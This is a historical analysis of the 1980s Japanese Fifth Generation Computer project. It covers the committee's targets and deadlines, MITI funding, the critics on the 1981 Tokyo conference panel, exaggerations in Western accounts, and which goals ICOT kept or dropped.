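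GOG ran five to seven and a half times as fast on sixteen processors as on one, but it was still a weak player. A single-processor version won two games and lost three in a November 1991 tournament that included the previous year's top five programs. Nitta and Wong reasonably concluded that it was among the best Go programs of its day, but judged it only stronger than a beginner and "considerably weaker than an average player".

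That rules out 1 dan, though GOG may have been near the committee's interim target of 10 kyu. Nitta and Wong did not give it a rank, and a rank would have been less precise than it sounds. In 1995, according to computer-go.info, two trainee professionals of about amateur 6 dan gave HandTalk, a leading program of the 1990s, 13 stones and lost. That suggests a strength of at least 8 kyu, which is better than the interim target. In 1998 an amateur 5 kyu gave it 20 stones and won, which suggests 25 kyu or worse, far below the target. The amateur played the commercial version, which may have been weaker, but people can also learn a program's faults and exploit them.

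### When others reached the targets

Programs reached dan level on internet Go servers by about 2010. Most of the improvement came from a method that developers introduced in 2006, in which the program plays out thousands of partly random games from a position and favours the moves that win most often. These programs needed much less human knowledge of Go than GOG had used, although Nitta and Wong had suggested that the real need might be better languages for representing human thinking. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined this kind of search with neural networks, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best professionals, by four games to one.

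Dictation software exceeded the committee's vocabulary target earlier, at least in English. Dragon Systems released DragonDictate in 1990 with a vocabulary of about 30,000 words, but users had to pause after each one. Its successor, NaturallySpeaking, accepted continuous speech in 1997. Neither product analysed meaning as the committee had intended, though this probably made little difference to people who only wanted a typed letter.

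Writing large programs from ordinary descriptions became practical much later, with the large language models of the 2020s. Those models also made open-ended spoken conversation with a computer common. In 2025 Google added live speech translation to its Meet video calls, and Apple added it to its AirPods earphones.

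## The timetable and how firm the promises were

### Three possible deadlines

The committee whose report JIPDEC published gave only one calendar year as a deadline, planning to complete prototypes "in the target year of 1990". Elsewhere it wrote that it expected to reach its target in ten years, but it did not say when the ten years began. They would end in autumn 1991 if counted from the report's publication, or in 1990 if counted from 1980, when, by Furukawa's account, the committee settled the project's objectives.

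MITI planned a later deadline. Okamatsu, its director of electronics policy, told the closing panel of the Tokyo conference that the project would take ten years from the next fiscal year, according to JIPDEC's printed minutes. Japan's fiscal year begins in April, so the ten years would end in March 1992. Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, also dated the project's start to April 1982. The deadline had therefore moved by more than a year before the work began, and Okamatsu did not present this as a change.

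The committee also expected fifth-generation machines to be widely used in the 1990s and to become that decade's core computers. This left little time to turn a prototype into a product. Toda, the NTT engineer on the panel, thought commercializing the results of basic research would take more than ten times as much effort as the research itself. If he was right, even a prototype finished on schedule in 1990 would have needed a far larger workforce to be in wide use by the mid-1990s.

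The committee named no budget, but Okamatsu gave some figures. The government had set aside ¥15 million for preparatory studies in fiscal 1981, and MITI had asked for about ¥500 million for the project's first year. MITI wanted about ¥10 billion for the first three years, roughly $43 million at the time. The Ministry of Finance had not agreed to this, and Okamatsu described a "heated debate" with its officials "day after day". Okamatsu gave no figure for the remaining seven years, so the final targets had no funding when the committee announced them.

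### From six designs to one or two

The committee divided the project into initial, interim and final stages. It put no dates on them, but it wanted to set and evaluate targets every three to four years, which fits the phases of three, four and three years that Okamatsu described. Combining the two plans gives this timetable:

| Stage | Implied dates | Machines | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | April 1982 to March 1985 | Test six designs by simulation and build parts of some | Specify the core language and collect data |
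| Interim | April 1985 to March 1989 | Cut six designs to three and build medium-sized experimental machines | Meet the interim targets and draft the final specifications |
| Final | April 1989 to March 1992 | Cut three designs to one or two and build the prototypes | Meet the final targets and combine the software with the machines |

Only one interim target had its own date. The committee wanted the trial question-answering system in five years, which meant late 1986 or early 1987, about halfway through the interim stage. The other interim targets were presumably due when that stage ended in March 1989.

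The six designs were the logic programming, data flow and relational algebra machines, a functional machine, a machine for abstract data types, and an improved version of the conventional von Neumann computer. The functional machine was for programs written as mathematical functions. Abstract data types are a way of dividing a large program into parts that each keep some data together with the operations allowed on it.

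The committee expected to merge some of these designs and discard others. For example, it might combine the functional machine with the data flow machine. It preferred to have two lines of work by the final stage, a logic programming machine for inference and a database machine for stored knowledge.

The committee hoped to build the data flow method into both, but admitted that the theory was incomplete. It put off setting exact targets until it had interim results. The data flow figures were therefore weaker promises than the promised inference speed, which did not depend on any one design. ICOT's final machines were not data flow computers, and the committee's procedure allowed for that.

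### Numbers, abilities and predictions

The numerical targets were the plan's firmest statements, though the committee worded even these with some care. It wrote that the inference function would be "aimed at a maximum performance" of 100 million to 1 billion inferences a second. "Maximum" means the speed of the largest machine, so a slow personal model would not have broken the promise.

The committee was less exact about general abilities. It wanted computers to understand vague requests, learn from the problems they solved, write and modify their own programs, and handle matters of common sense without instructions, but it gave no test for any of these. A program that learned one rule from ten examples would "learn" in some sense but would not be much use to a doctor or an engineer. The numerical targets can make some of these abilities more definite. For example, a reader can judge "answers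 specialists' questions" by the targets for vocabulary and rules.

The committee did not promise a machine as intelligent as a person by 1990 or 1992, though its statements are easy to misread that way. In the summary at the front of the report, it wrote that the systems' intelligence would improve greatly "to approach that of a human being". In the chapter on how to run the project, it described a series of steps "leading ultimately to" processing "of a standard comparable to human brain", and separated these from the target it expected to reach in ten years. The two passages are compatible, because a machine could approach human intelligence and still be a long way from it.

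Its predictions about society were the loosest. The committee believed the 1990s would bring robots "possessing senses and high intelligence approaching those of human beings". They would work in space, on the seabed and in deep mines, as well as in farming, forestry, transport and nursing. General-purpose robots would make small factories nearly as productive as large companies. In 1996 Honda showed a humanoid robot that could walk and climb stairs, but it had nothing like human senses or intelligence.

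The committee expected offices to store and exchange documents electronically, use less paper, translate text automatically, and give managers terminals with direct access to databases and simulations. It expected households to use decision-support systems to plan their finances and schedules. Offices did move to electronic documents in the 1990s, but they used ordinary personal computers and networks rather than fifth-generation machines.

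The committee contradicted itself about food. In the chapter on social effects it hoped for full self-sufficiency, but in the opening summary it called this impossible because Japan was short of land and natural resources. The pessimistic view was correct, as domestic production supplied a little over half of Japan's food calories in 1980 and about 40% in 2000.

The committee correctly forecast that people aged 65 or over would make up about 12% of the population in 1990. But this forecast depended on births many decades earlier and had nothing to do with computers.

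The committee acknowledged that the form of the new society was difficult to foresee. It felt certain only that fifth-generation computers would trigger developments "heretofore undreamed of", a prediction too vague to test.

### When could the targets change?

The committee wrote that it was difficult to set a rigid target for long-term research, and it counted finding the right target among the project's most important research topics. The target had to be ambitious enough to encourage original work but still economically feasible. The committee planned to make its targets more precise at the start of the interim stage and again at the start of the final stage, and to amend the final target if developments elsewhere required it.

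It also wrote that discovering early that an approach would fail was "no less important than a successful end". This is sensible advice for research, because engineers who learn in the third year that a design cannot work can spend the remaining seven years on a better one.

The committee combined these qualifications, which could seem to excuse any result, with stricter rules. It wanted the interim targets to rest on concrete grounds so that people could judge the project by them. Once the committee had fixed the final target, researchers were to keep it in full view as far as possible. The project's basic ideas had to be written down, and nobody was to change them without clearly finding an error.

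These rules allow the project to announce a revised target, but they do not excuse missing one. Suppose the project had lowered its speed target from 100 million to 50 million inferences a second at the start of the final stage and explained why. It would have been fair to judge the later work by the new figure, while still recording that the original forecast was too high. If the project had kept the original target and reached only 50 million, it would have missed.

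The remark about negative results applies most naturally to methods. It covers abandoning a computer design that does not work, but missing the required speed would still be a failure.

### The panel of 22 October

The conference's closing panel let outsiders question the plan before the project began. Most speakers admired the plan, but several thought the committee had paid too little attention to how people would use the machines.

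C. Read, who directed a research organization owned by the major British banks, made the strongest criticism. He warned that information technology already made surveillance easier, and called "deliberately engineered bureaucratic inefficiency" the best protection of liberty he knew. He also worried about jobs. Displaced workers had moved from farming into manufacturing, and then from manufacturing into services. If computers took over services too, he saw no other sector where people could find work.

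Read wanted research on the social uses of the machines to begin at once, alongside the engineering. He argued that its objectives should be specific, not "statements that no-one can disagree with". This was a fair criticism of the committee's four social needs, which had no measurable goals. He also proposed what he called "in-expert systems", which would divide a complex task into simple jobs and combine the results, so that less skilled people could work together on it. He said he had done this once in the Middle East and it had worked well. He would support the project enthusiastically if it included such research, but otherwise he had "grave reservations".

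J.-L. Lions, a mathematician and then president of the French research institute INRIA, liked most of the plan and expected at least parts of it to succeed. His one criticism was that "the users have not been consulted enough", though he acknowledged that there might have been consultations he did not know about. Only two of the committee's 22 members represented users, which gives his criticism some support.

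P. J. Riganati of the US National Bureau of Standards reminded the audience of the theoretical limits that the logicians Kurt Gödel and Alfred Tarski had found in the 1930s. Gödel had proved that any consistent set of axioms and mechanical rules rich enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable and cannot prove its own consistency. Riganati thought the project's designers should consider these limits when building logic-based machines.

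The theorem was not a serious obstacle to most of what the committee wanted, because a machine can work out that whales breathe air without a complete theory of arithmetic. A related result matters more in practice. It shows that no general test can determine whether a program's search for an answer will ever end. A machine that has found nothing after an hour may be about to succeed or may go on searching forever. Its designers can impose a time limit, but a search that runs out of time does not establish that the answer is no.

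Riganati also said that ambiguity is part of what makes language rich, and that it increases from prose to poetry to music. The committee mostly regarded ambiguity as a defect to remove from users' requests. It did recognize that the machine would have to make its full answers somewhat vague and incomplete to summarize them, but it set no target for doing this well.

His most useful suggestion was that the planners publish a list of what the project was not, with detailed reasons for their choices, and invite written criticism. He thought nobody could judge whether the project was too broad or too narrow without knowing its resources. He expected significant successes and also significant failures that would teach people a great deal. Schorr, an IBM researcher who spoke from the floor, also called the work high-risk and expected some of it to fail.

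Okamatsu answered some of the social concerns. He said the government was already studying privacy and the regulation of communication lines, and regarded computer security as a major challenge. Unemployment was not yet serious in Japan, but he agreed that both it and public fears of an "over-managed society" needed attention. But these government policies were separate from the project, and he did not offer to add social research with its own targets to it. He also admitted that the conference might have disappointed people who had hoped for a clear answer about what a fifth-generation computer was.

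Moto-oka, who chaired the panel, accepted that the main criticism seemed to be the neglect of applications. He said that the project lacked the resources to become much broader and that finding a compromise would be a major question from then on. He compared the project to the space shuttle, which was meant to support many experiments that its builders had not chosen. On that view, the committee's job was to provide the machine, and other people would find uses for it. This aim was narrower than solving the social problems described at the start of the committee's report.

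### How the promises grew abroad

Some Western descriptions stayed close to the plan. Warren's *A view of the fifth generation and its impact* (1982) described a national project to develop "highly innovative computer systems for the 1990s". That phrase covers both the prototypes and the later machines, and does not specify a level of intelligence.

Gaines complained that journalists had confused the Fifth Generation project with another MITI programme, the National Superspeed Computer Project, an eight-year effort begun in January 1982 to build a conventional supercomputer capable of 10 billion floating-point operations a second. The Fifth Generation committee had planned only about 1 billion for its own parallel machine for scientific calculation, so a reader who confused the two projects would have thought it had promised ten times the numerical speed it had.

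Gaines kept the two projects separate, but his account made the promises larger. He quoted Moto-oka as writing in 1982 that the machines' intelligence would improve "to match that of a human being". Both of JIPDEC's English versions have "approach" instead of "match". Gaines may have taken the stronger word from the conference volume that Moto-oka edited. But "match" removes the distinction between the ten-year target and the ultimate aim of processing comparable to the human brain. Gaines also predicted that computer technology would become universal, "operating at the level of the mind of man".

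Gaines also gave the project a commercial purpose that the committee had not stated. By his figures, chip makers were producing about 25 chips a year for every person in the world, and he argued that in the long run only consumers could absorb so many. Computers therefore had to become easy and attractive enough for everyone to use at home. This may explain well why such a project made economic sense, but it led him to include the simulation of "real and fantasy worlds" among the requirements, and none of the committee's 26 research themes covered fantasy worlds.

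Gaines questioned the publicity, recalling that researchers had oversold artificial intelligence in the 1960s and suffered a backlash in the 1970s. He asked whether the same thing was happening again.

### What ICOT kept

When ICOT took over the work in 1982, many of the same people stayed in charge. According to Gaines, Moto-oka chaired the main committee that set ICOT's policy, while Karatsu, Aiso and Fuchi chaired sub-committees, and Fuchi also became the institute's director. ICOT had 40 researchers on loan from industry. The committee had earlier recommended something close to this: a small central body that would borrow staff, contract out much of the research and supervise it.

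Gaines called Karatsu's group the Social Needs Sub-Committee, although its official subject in 1980 had been systematization technology. The new name is weak evidence that ICOT had accepted Read's advice, because Karatsu had already given the conference's talk on social needs and Gaines described no programme of social research at ICOT.

Of the committee's numerical targets, ICOT most clearly kept the one for inference speed. It still aimed for a parallel machine that would eventually reach 1 billion inferences a second, the top of the committee's range, and in the early 1980s it still intended to use data flow techniques. Its immediate goals were much more modest. The first was a sequential inference machine, which would carry out one step at a time, with a planned start in December 1983. Its target speed of 30,000 inferences a second was less than a third of the minimum the committee had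 wanted for a personal machine.

The targets for particular tasks fared worse, since ICOT left translation to others and seems to have done little on speech or pictures. Fuchi said openly that translation was not directly part of the project, so dropping it counts as an announced change under the committee's own rules. ICOT withdrew from the target of 90% accuracy in translation rather than trying to reach it and failing.

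The ten-year schedule also survived, but whether the project met its speed target depends on the deadline used. ICOT was probably far below the minimum speed at the end of 1990, but had reached it on simple programs by its demonstrations in June 1992. The fairer deadline for judging the committee's forecast is 1990, because the committee chose that year, while March 1992 is fairer for judging ICOT, because the government planned to give the project ten years and work did not start until April 1982.
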